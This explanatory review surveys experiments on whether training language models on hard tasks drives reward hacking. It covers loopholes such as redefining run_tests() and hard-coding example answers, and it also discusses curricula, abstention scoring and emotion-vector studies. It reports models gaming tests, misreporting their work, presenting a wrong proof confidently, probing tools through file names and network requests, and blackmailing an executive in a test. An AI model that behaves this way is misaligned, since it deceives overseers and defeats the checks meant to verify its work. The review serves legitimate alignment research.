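To find out whether training on hard tasks causes models to cheat, researchers have to train copies of the same model on tasks of different difficulty, all with the same loophole. Counting how often trained models cheat can't show the cause. Several researchers have run such training experiments, mostly with small models and loopholes they planted themselves.

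### Hard, medium and easy programming problems

The most direct comparison is in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on LeetCode programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The prompt named `run_tests()` as the function that would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own `run_tests()`, the environment ran that instead of the real tests, so a version that checked nothing would pass any program. A working overwrite earned as much as a correct solution, so it was a substitute shortcut.

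Each of the three training sets had 992 problems:

| Training set | Selection | Honest success at the start | Average points for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | No problems that the model solved in all 16 trial attempts | 20% | 1.1 |
| Medium | Random sample of the whole pool | 38% | 1.6 |
| Easy | Easiest problems in the pool | 49% | 2.0 |

The last column follows from the reward formula if the code always compiles. A working overwrite earned 3.5 points on any problem.

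Wong and colleagues trained the model ten times on each set, with the problems in a different order each time. All ten runs on the hard set ended up hacking, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. If difficulty made no difference, the four runs that didn't hack would all be on the easy set about once in 23 times, so the evidence is good but not overwhelming. Hacking also became dominant about 70 steps later on the easy set, in runs of 400 steps. The trend was the same when they penalized suspicious answers during training.

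The definition of a hacking run may exaggerate the difference. A run counted as hacking once hacks outnumbered correct solutions, and a program that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem didn't count as a hack. Both rules make it harder for runs on easy problems to count as hacking, which could explain part of the 70-step delay. The definition matters less for the four runs that never met it if overwriting tends to replace real solutions once it becomes common.

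The easy set might also have delayed hacking until after training ended. To check, Wong and colleagues continued the easy runs to step 800, and neither the hacking rate nor the model's skill changed much. They lacked the resources to extend the other runs. The training schedule lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run, so the check is weaker evidence if the later updates were small.

Some runs may have escaped hacking because the model's early overwrites were unreliable. Even on the easy set, a reliable overwrite earned 1.5 points more than the average honest attempt, so easier problems narrowed the shortcut's advantage without reversing it. But sometimes the model wrote its own tests and its program failed even those. If an early overwrite works a third of the time, it passes more often than honest attempts on the hard set, which succeed 20% of the time, but less often than honest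 attempts on the easy set, which succeed 49% of the time. Training on the easy set could therefore discourage the shortcut before the model learned to use it well. Wong and colleagues give a similar but more general explanation, that a larger supply of correct answers holds hacking back.

The hard set resembles the output of a difficulty filter, because it comes from the same pool as the medium set, minus the problems the model always solved. The two-pools calculation predicted that such a filter would help a substitute shortcut, and Wong and colleagues did find more hacking on harder sets. However, they selected problems only once, before training, and kept those the model never solved. A live filter would discard many of those until an attempt passed.

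### When honest reward runs short

Switching to an easier set of problems changes many things, including the length of the programs and the kinds of algorithm they need. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) separates the effect of how much reward the model can earn honestly from the effects of these other differences. During training in its experiments, the model first tried to hack and failed, then went back to solving problems, and finally returned to hacking and succeeded.

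The researchers first replaced a mix of medium and hard tasks with a mix of easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, then kept solving tasks without returning to hacking. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved fewer tasks even in the easier mix, and it went back to hacking. The same tasks can therefore keep one model from returning to hacking but not another, because the effect depends on how often the model in training can solve them.

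In a second experiment, the researchers limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models went back to hacking sooner. This is stronger evidence that scarce honest reward causes hacking, because the tasks and the loophole stayed the same.

A difficulty filter may have the same effect, depending on which groups it discards. Dynamic sampling shouldn't, because it discards only groups that would have produced no update. A window with an upper cutoff of 0.8 also discards groups in which 14 of 16 attempts succeed. Those groups would have reinforced honest solutions and heavily penalized any failed shortcuts, so removing them is closer to what the limit did.

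The timing of hacking in other experiments fits this explanation. In the puzzles where models could rewrite their own test, Khalifa and colleagues found that cheating began when the share of puzzles that models really solved levelled off or fell. The cheating may have caused the fall in the two models whose real success fell, but honest progress more plausibly stalled first in the two whose success levelled off.

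Rewarding honest attempts more often doesn't always reduce hacking. Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for each test a program passed. The first successful hacks then received smaller advantages, because the other attempts in their groups had higher scores. Hacking took slightly longer to spread after its discovery, but the delay was small enough to be chance, and the final amount of hacking was about the same. Partial credit shrinks the difference in reward between a shortcut and a failed attempt, but it doesn't make the model any better at solving the problem.

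### Putting the easy problems first

The order of the problems matters as well as the mix. Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs from two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the model could overwrite `run_tests()` on what appear to be the same 992 problems as in Wong and colleagues' hard set. In the other 20, it could hard-code the answers to examples shown in the prompt. The runs covered 33 recipes, or combinations of settings such as the model, the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate. Deng and colleagues defined hacking onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

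A single run with the larger model took about 49 GPU-hours, so Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to compare recipes before training. It ignores the model's parameters and tracks only what the model does on each problem:

1. The untrained model attempts every problem many times (1,024 times in the overwrite runs). The results give each problem's starting chances of a correct solution, a hack or anything else.
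2. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws outcomes at random from these chances.
3. It scores each outcome against the rest of its group, as GRPO does, and adjusts the chances on all problems, including those outside the batch. It estimates the size of these effects from a few real runs.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the end of the run. A hundred simulated runs give a range of likely onsets.

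Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one. Its predictions were off by 11.3% on average, while predictions based on five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate, probably because no run reached onset. This lowered both averages. The 23.5% error shows that onset varies enough by chance that even the median of five runs is only a rough guide to the next five.

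The simulator also needed more than the model's initial tendency to hack. In the real runs, models that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach onset, and the same model reached onset at very different times under different training recipes.

Training on the easy problems first made hacking start earlier than many other orders did. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from the easy training set, because Deng and colleagues reordered the problems without adding easy ones. Their possible explanation, which they didn't test separately, is that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct solutions are available to compete with a hack.

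This comparison may be the most informative one here about what a filter does over time, because a filter that keeps replacing mastered problems also moves training from easy to hard. If the explanation is right, a filter could suppress a substitute shortcut early in training and favour it later. The match isn't exact because Deng and colleagues sorted the problems by the starting model's results and didn't update the order as the model learned. A filter that holds the success rate near one half would also avoid a stretch in which every problem is too hard.

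Deng and colleagues then designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, and picked the four that did best in the simulator. In real training on the same problems with the same loophole, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders: random, easy first, most-hacked problems first, and most-hacked problems last. The true delay may be longer, because the average counts a run that never reached onset as reaching it at its last step.

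The simulator can also rank problems by how much a hack on one makes hacks on others more likely. In the runs with visible examples, the top-ranked problem was about coloring a grid, and one hacking program returned 580986 for a 5-by-5 grid, an answer copied from the example. Incorrect programs that passed the examples through ordinary mistakes were much more common at first, but hard-coding eventually dominated. This fits the idea that a trick spreads between problems more easily if it works on all of them.

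### A hidden reward for "silver"

All the shortcuts so far replaced the work of solving the problem. Prime Intellect, a company that sells training services, tested a shortcut that a model could take in addition to doing the task. It trained Llama 3.2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, to write short texts that followed a list of rules, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The visible part of the reward measured how well a text followed the rules. A hidden part went to any text that contained the word "silver", which the prompt never mentioned.

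The prompts and the hidden reward stayed the same. Only the scoring of the rules changed:

| Scoring of the rules | Visible reward during training | Steps to 50% of the hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| A text must follow every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Following any one rule is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
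| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model, somewhat more slowly when the task was trivial, and most slowly when the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect concludes that moderately difficult tasks are the most robust to reward hacking.

The word added the same reward in all five cases, so a difference in its reward can't explain the result, but competition within each group of attempts may. Suppose the word adds 0.1 to the reward and appears in one of 16 texts. If the other parts of the reward are equal, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives that text an advantage of 3.87, however small the reward for the word is. If the visible part of the reward varies between texts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the word gives its text an average advantage of only about 0.9. Without the division,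 variation in the visible part would add noise but leave the average push towards the word unchanged, so the competition would have to arise in some other way.

In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule against words containing the letter "v". The rule conflicted with the shortcut, which was to use the word "silver", but the word spread more easily than before. So many ordinary words contain a "v" that the visible reward stopped improving, which left the hidden reward as the main one the model could still increase.

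The five numbers are only suggestive. Prime Intellect gives one number for each condition, and the two conditions in which the model could improve differ by 19 steps, almost as much as the 20 steps between the first row and the fourth. In a different setting, Deng and colleagues' results show how much onset can vary between runs of the same recipe. The model is also very small, training lasted only 100 steps, and the article promotes free credits for the company's training service. But the code is public and a run costs less than a dollar, so the experiment is easy to repeat.

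If the pattern holds, a difficulty filter might slow the spread of add-on shortcuts. A filter based only on the visible reward would drop tasks on which every text scores 0 or every text scores 1, and the word spread fastest in those conditions. But a trainer usually can't separate the two parts of a reward. A filter based on the total reward would keep such a task as soon as one text contained the word, because the scores would then differ.

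Prime Intellect's results agree with those of Wong and colleagues on very hard tasks but differ on very easy ones. They differ because the shortcuts were of different kinds. Training on easy tasks protects against shortcuts that replace a solution, like the overwrite, but not against those added to one, like "silver".

### Shortcuts the model has to find first

Training can reinforce a shortcut only after the model has tried it. Prime Intellect tested how much a shortcut's initial rarity slows its spread by rewarding different words in stories about an ancient forest. "Forgotten" appeared in 7.8% of stories before training and in half of them after 11 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training ended at step 100. Being rare at the start delayed these shortcuts but didn't prevent them, at least when a single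 word was enough to earn the reward.

With more attempts per problem, a model is more likely to discover a hack early in training. If it hacks in one of every 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Deng and colleagues found that hacking could start at an earlier training step as they increased the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 32 and 64. However, each step with 64 attempts per problem used four times as many attempts in total as a step with 16, so the model didn't necessarily find the hack after fewer attempts.

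Dynamic sampling has a similar side effect because it generates extra attempts for each learning step. A rare shortcut could therefore appear after fewer learning steps in a filtered run than in an unfiltered one, even if its reward were no higher.

Whether a model discovers a shortcut at all can depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes an experiment in which a language model judged answers to mathematics problems. In five of ten runs, the model in training found a flaw in the judge and collapsed. Of the wrong answers that the judge accepted, 88% were empty. Because the flaw was so simple, a low reward for exploiting it doesn't easily explain why the other five runs didn't collapse.

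Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, varied the difficulty of the shortcut itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a hint in the prompt. The simplest hint was the answer itself, while the others required one to three steps of calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 to get 12. With the direct hint, the model earned nearly the full reward within a few training steps. Each extra calculation slowed learning, but in every version the reward eventually came close to its maximum. The researchers chose hard problems to encourage the model to use the hint, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have learned to solve easier problems honestly instead of using a three-step hint.

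Khalifa and colleagues suggest that harder problems can also make a shortcut harder to carry out. Every trained model they tested cheated less often on LeetCode problems than on the simpler ones in HumanEval. They ran this test after training, but the same effect during training would reduce the reward from the shortcut on the problems where honest work earns the least.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows how hard it can be for models to discover exploits. EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier, and put disguised clues in the problem descriptions. It tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' scores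 grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs.

Yet a smaller model from the same family hacked in all ten of Wong and colleagues' runs on the hard set. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is the loopholes. Wong and colleagues used one that worked on every problem, and their prompt named the function to overwrite. EleutherAI used 26, each for a different verifier, so success with one didn't necessarily help with another.

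Models also differ in how often they try shortcuts they can find. EleutherAI trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to hack, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS still used about 25% and Qwen less than 5%. So a model that can find a shortcut may still rarely try it, which would slow the shortcut's spread in training at any level of difficulty.

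### A curriculum held near 50%

None of these experiments compared a live difficulty filter with no filter. They changed the dataset, the shape of the reward, the order of the problems or the shortcut:

| Experiment | What changed | Closest equivalent in a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, hard and medium sets | Problems the model always solved | An upper limit, applied once before training |
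| *From Rebound to Remedy*, limit on correct attempts | Number of correct attempts used in each update | Discarding groups with many successes |
| Deng and colleagues, easy-first order | Order of the problems | Moving to harder problems as the model improves |
| Prime Intellect | Scoring of the visible task | Selecting tasks whose visible scores vary |

*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, came closer to training with a live filter, although it had no unfiltered run for comparison. The project trained a coding agent with 4 billion parameters on about 1,500 artificial software tasks, in five rounds. Before each round, another model wrote new tasks, and the current agent attempted them. If the agent solved a task too often or too rarely, the other model revised it, for example by making the description more or less specific. The target success rate was 50%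 for the first four rounds, and above zero but no higher than 50% for the fifth. During training, the trainer also discarded groups of attempts that all had the same result.

Kim and colleagues searched the agent's work on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, for signs of hacking. Automatic rules flagged suspicious attempts, and a panel of three language models judged them. About 2 to 3% of attempts contained a hack in each round, while the success rate rose from 49.1% after the first round to 61.5% after the fifth. Most of the hacks weakened a test that the benchmark restores before grading, so they couldn't affect the score. The researchers report that no solved task depended on a hack, but in their appendix they describe one successful repair as a confirmed case of effective hacking.

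The low hacking rate shows that training on tasks the agent solves about half the time doesn't inevitably make hacking common, but it is weaker evidence that the curriculum kept hacking low. The training tasks had hidden tests, so the agent may have had few chances to earn reward by cheating. The hacks were also counted on the benchmark, not on the training tasks, where a shortcut would first have earned reward. An agent trained on unselected tasks with the same protections might have hacked just as often, less often or more often.

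### The price of easier tasks

Easier training tasks would be a poor safeguard if models learned much less from them. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, models trained on the easy set scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on the hard set when tested without the loophole, even though the test problems came from the same pool as the hard set. But hacking had damaged the skills of the models trained on the hard set, and they might have learned more from that set if there had been no loophole. Measuring how much less models learn from easier problems, if at all, would require training on both sets without the loophole.

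Deng and colleagues' selected orders also appear to improve learning. Before onset, the share of correct solutions without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms than with the ordinary orders. But onset came almost twice as late with the selected orders, so those models had more time to learn. A developer who stops training at onset would get this gain, but the result doesn't show that models learn more per step with the selected orders.

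*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared training in order of difficulty with training in random order on artificial reasoning tasks, using several families of models and the same amount of training. Going from easy to hard had no consistent advantage, either in training on worked examples or in reinforcement learning. If that also holds for programming, a developer could give up an easy-first order to delay hacking without losing much.

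Kim and colleagues found that after four rounds of training at a target of 50%, a fifth round of the same kind brought smaller gains. They got further improvement by allowing harder tasks and using a stronger model to write them. Because they changed both at once, the benefit of harder tasks alone is uncertain, but the results suggest that moderately difficult tasks can become less useful as a model improves.

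A developer could instead train on hard tasks and keep some mastered ones to penalize failed shortcuts. If mastered tasks made up a fifth of each batch, a fifth of the attempts would normally produce no update. Losing those updates is worthwhile only against shortcuts that replace solving the task and sometimes fail, not against an overwrite that always works or an add-on like the hidden word.

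## Hard tasks where stopping earns nothing

When honest attempts at a hard task keep failing, a model can try again, take a shortcut, or stop and report that it couldn't finish. Most verifiers give such a report the same zero as a wrong answer, so even an unreliable shortcut earns more reward on average than stopping.

### The value of "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this kind of scoring to explain why models state plausible falsehoods instead of expressing uncertainty. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

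If a grader awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" always earns 0, while an answer with any chance of being right earns more on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a grader, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

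Their argument concerns benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which learn people's preference for confident answers from human ratings.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). Answering then pays only if the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. Applied to training, the rule would give these average scores:

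| What the model does | Chance of acceptance | Right-or-wrong scoring | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports it | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −6.50 |
| Works honestly on a task it solves once in 64 tries | 1.6% | 0.02 | −0.97 | −8.84 |
| Uses a nearly reliable exploit | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The penalty makes blind guessing worse than stopping, but a reliable exploit still earns more than stopping. Honest work on very hard tasks also now loses points, so a model might learn to give up on them before it learns to solve them. That would be a problem for a developer who selects hard tasks to teach new skills.

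A filter that favours low pass rates means the model more often has to choose between stopping and carrying on. If every accepted attempt is honest, half of attempts end without a solution on a task with a 50% pass rate, and 98% do on a task with a pass rate of one in 64. However, each choice has less effect on training when the pass rate is low. Under right-or-wrong scoring, honest persistence earns an average of 0.5 more than stopping on the first task and 0.016 more on the second. If the model stops equally often on both, training discourages stopping about 32 times as strongly on the first task as on the second, or about 17 times with GRPO's normalization and groups of 16.

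The difference in reward between stopping and continuing is larger if the hard task has a shortcut. If honest work never succeeds and the shortcut passes the verifier 30% of the time, stopping and honest work both earn 0 while the shortcut earns 0.3 on average, so the model is rewarded for continuing only if it cheats.

### Rewarding a model for admitting failure

Developers can avoid discouraging honest work on hard tasks by giving credit for stopping only on tasks they know to be impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the system card for a model released in August 2025, describes training of this kind. OpenAI gave the model coding tasks with obstacles it couldn't remove, tools that didn't work, and requests with essential information missing. It rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI then compared the new model with its predecessor, o3:

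| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized, AbstentionBench | 44% | 53% |

A response counted as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, for example by describing an image that wasn't there. In conversations representative of real use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from a near-final version of the new model.

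The improvements are large, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much this training contributed. The first three tests also closely resemble the training tasks. On AbstentionBench, which other researchers designed, the improvement was much smaller.

Reporting failure honestly is also different from refusing to cheat. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, GPT-5 almost never cheated when a strict prompt told it to stop and explain, but it often cheated when the instructions were looser.

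Credit for abstaining also helps only if the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models can give wrong answers by repeating common misconceptions as well as by guessing. A model that is confidently wrong would answer even with a high threshold.

### Learning never to stop

In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, published in July 2026, 1a3orn argues that current training teaches models to persist no matter what. The essay starts by noting that models still hack, even though developers know that flawed environments reward hacking and have probably been fixing them. OpenAI's more recent system card, *GPT-5.6*, reports that GPT-5.6 tends to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more than GPT-5.5 did.

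The essay offers two main explanations, both of which 1a3orn calls speculative. The first is about stopping and has three steps.

Many training environments have no user the model could report to when it is stuck. A model that has tried every legitimate technique gets no reward for saying so and can earn one only by making further attempts, so over many such tasks it may learn never to stop.

A developer might respond by adding tasks that reward the model for stopping, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. But the model finds out almost immediately that the file is missing. If no training task turns out to be impossible after, say, ten million tokens of work, the model may learn to report failure only on short tasks. It might at first report failure on long tasks too, but training would then penalize it for doing so.

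A third problem, even for a developer who covers long tasks, is that the many companies and contractors who build training environments may disagree about when a software engineer should ask for clarification, deliver a slightly different feature, or advise against the whole project. If the model can't find a consistent rule, its safest way to earn reward is to work on the task regardless. 1a3orn admits to having no direct evidence of this inconsistency.

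OpenAI's results fit the first step, since the model trained to admit failure misreported its work less often than its predecessor. They don't test the second step, because they don't separate obstacles the model met immediately from those it met after working for a long time.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, gives an example of extreme persistence. The model needed a command-line tool to answer a simple question, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts, some of which tried to get information out through file names and network requests, before drafting an apology for being unable to answer. 1a3orn's explanation would predict this behaviour, but a single transcript can't show which kind of training caused it.

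### A state resembling desperation

1a3orn's second explanation would apply even if every verifier were perfect. It has four steps:

1. Developers train mainly on tasks that the model usually fails but can solve at least once in 64 attempts.
2. While working on such tasks, the model is often in an internal state resembling desperation, even in attempts that eventually succeed.
3. This state makes cheating more likely.
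4. When an honest attempt succeeds, training reinforces the computations that led to it, including the inclination to cheat.

The first step applies to only some filters. Dynamic sampling with groups of 64 can select tasks this hard, but most published filters that target a particular pass rate aim for about one half. 1a3orn also cites an Epoch AI investigation, which found that developers seek to buy environments at the edge of their models' ability, but that description may also fit tasks a model solves half the time.

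The third step has the best evidence. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with each emotion. They call each pattern an emotion vector, and stress that these patterns don't show whether the model feels anything.

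The researchers then gave the model programming tasks with requirements it couldn't meet honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered cheating. The model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a fast program that worked only for lists with that property. Once the program passed, the vector's activity fell.

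To test whether the desperation vector caused cheating, the researchers strengthened it while the model worked on similar tasks. The model cheated more often, and strengthening the "calm" vector made it cheat less often. In a separate test, an early version of the model blackmailed a company executive in 22% of runs, and the two vectors again changed the rate in opposite directions. Strengthening desperation sometimes increased cheating on the programming tasks without any sign of emotion in the model's written reasoning, so a monitor that looks for frantic language could miss it.

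These experiments show that activity resembling desperation can cause cheating, but the researchers set the vector's strength themselves, so the results don't establish how much of the cheating on ordinary hard tasks comes from such activity.

The evidence for the second step is thinner. Anthropic's system card reports that the "desperate" and "frustrated" vectors were more active in Mythos Preview when it repeatedly failed at a task, and that this sometimes preceded reward hacking. In one case, the model had to prove an inequality that couldn't be proved as stated. Activity of the "desperate" vector rose as the model's attempts failed, then dropped when the model decided to prove only a trivial case with some variables set to zero. The model returned to this approach 56 times and finally presented an incorrect proof with confidence.

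Such cases make the second step plausible, but they don't show how common the state is in training. Anthropic found that emotion vectors mostly reflect what the model is currently reading or writing rather than a lasting mood. The state could still appear repeatedly on hard tasks, but it wouldn't necessarily carry over from one task to the next unless training strengthened it. In Sonnet 4.5, training after the initial text-prediction stage made vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and intense ones such as "exasperated" less active. That doesn't suggest a general shift towards frantic states, although Anthropic's examples don't include desperation.

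### Honest solutions, suspicious reasoning

1a3orn bases the fourth step on an experiment called *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the only way to pass all the tests was to write special code for the wrong one. The experiment had four stages:

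1. A prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its program. It did so in 28% of attempts.
2. The researchers generated ten attempts at each problem and selected honest ones. They used a language model and manual checks to remove any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model to imitate these examples, including the reasoning, but without the prompt that had permitted special-casing.
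4. They tested it on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original one, although none of the programs it had imitated contained a hack. The reasoning before those programs probably explains the increase. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered writing code to get around the wrong test before it wrote a correct program.

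The same examples also increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For every model, training without the permissive prompt led to more hacking than training with it. This difference therefore doesn't depend on a model learning from its own output.

This supports the general idea behind the fourth step, that training can reinforce reasoning about shortcuts even when it rewards only honest results. But the researchers generated the examples with a permissive prompt and removed it before training on them, while in ordinary reinforcement learning the model learns from its attempts under the same prompt that produced them. When the researchers used the same prompt for generating and training, hacking fell.

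A follow-up, *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, also found that the contrast between the generation and training prompts matters. Bad behaviour increases strongly when the prompt encourages it during generation but not during training, and it can decrease when the training prompt is the more encouraging of the two.

Reinforcement learning also penalizes failed shortcuts, which plain imitation of good examples doesn't do. The researchers write that their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, but they warn that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could also make it hack more, however accurate the checker is. They didn't test whether hard tasks have this effect.

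### Pressure, permission and being stuck

A small experiment tried to separate emotional pressure from permission to cheat. Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, gave a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters four programming tasks with constraints that no program could satisfy. After the first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages. Usman counted how many of the final responses contained phrases associated with shortcuts, such as "visible tests", and how many contained programs that passed all the visible tests:

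| Follow-up message | Shortcut phrases, out of 20 runs | Passed all visible tests, out of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 1 |
| Curiosity | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement | 0 | 5 |
| Shame | 0 | 6 |
| Approval (senior leaders are watching) | 0 | 10 |
| Threat | 2 | 9 |
| Urgency | 3 | 8 |
| Pressure (a narrow shortcut is acceptable) | 11 | 8 |

Usman concludes from the shortcut phrases that explicit permission matters more than stress, but the last column suggests otherwise. No program could satisfy the constraints, so any program that passed must have broken a rule or been fitted to the tests. By that measure, permission had no more effect than urgency, a threat or an audience.

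However, the calm and curious messages, unlike the others, also told the model that the constraint couldn't be satisfied. That information, rather than reduced pressure, may be why the model rarely responded to them with a program that passed.

Usman also tested adding internal vectors on four questions that each offered an honest option and a shortcut. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the pressure vector raised the probability of choosing the shortcut from 52% to 59%, and the calm vector lowered it to 45%. In the smaller model, the effects reversed: the pressure vector lowered the probability from 16% to 12%, and the calm vector raised it to 27%. The link Anthropic found in a large model may not hold for small ones, though four questions are too few to settle the matter.

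A reader of 1a3orn's essay questioned whether desperation is the right diagnosis. The reader argued that an intelligent system should try unusual means when normal ones fail, so the fault lies in which means it is willing to use. Another reader replied that this is true only if the problem is important enough, and that it is often better to tell the user what has failed and ask whether a risky alternative is acceptable.

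1a3orn replied that desperation and creative problem-solving involve different kinds of thinking. Desperation is a narrow search for anything that might work, regardless of the task's purpose. Creative problem-solving includes stepping back to ask whether the task is possible or whether the person who wrote it was confused. Models that hack seem to have lost some of the second kind. But 1a3orn is less certain about the role of desperation than about the failure to reward stopping.

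If the problem is that a model is willing to use illegitimate means, training it to respect limits and ask for help could work at any level of difficulty. ImpossibleBench offers some support for this view, because strict instructions reduced cheating even though the tasks remained impossible. If long stretches of failure themselves strengthen the tendency to cheat, developers would also have reason to change which tasks they train on.

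### Easier tasks as a remedy

A response to the essay, published in August 2026, proposes training on easier tasks, such as those a model solves in about four tries on average. It argues that a model working at the limit of its ability has no room for anything except what earns reward, so developers should accept slightly slower progress in exchange for better behaviour. It also suggests reserving heavy reinforcement learning for smaller programming models and training the largest models more lightly.

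The proposal doesn't depend on the theory about desperation. On a task the model solves once in four tries, a substitute shortcut has to succeed more than 25% of the time to earn more than honest work. If the model solves the task only once in 64 tries, the shortcut has to succeed just over 1.6% of the time. Easier tasks would help less against a reliable exploit, and they don't reduce the payoff of an add-on shortcut.

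A 25% target is also fairly moderate. Its tasks would be easier than those 1a3orn describes but harder than the typical task chosen by a filter centred on 50%, so a developer who switched from such a filter would make training harder.

Easier tasks wouldn't necessarily slow learning either. With groups of 16 attempts, 99% of groups produce an update at a pass rate of 25%, compared with 22% at a pass rate of one in 64. How much the model learns from each update is unknown, and very hard tasks might teach skills that easier ones don't.

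A commenter on the proposal illustrated the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose a hard task improves a model's abilities ten times as much as an easier one but adds a hundred times as much misbehaviour. A developer could replace each hard task with ten easier ones and get the same improvement with a tenth of the misbehaviour. With other numbers, the hard tasks could be the better choice.

None of the studies cited in the debate compares training at a success rate of about 25% with training at about 1.5%. In the closest experiment, Wong and colleagues compared hard and easy training sets and found more hacking on the hard one. But the model initially solved 20% of the hard set, which is much closer to the proposed target than to one success in 64.
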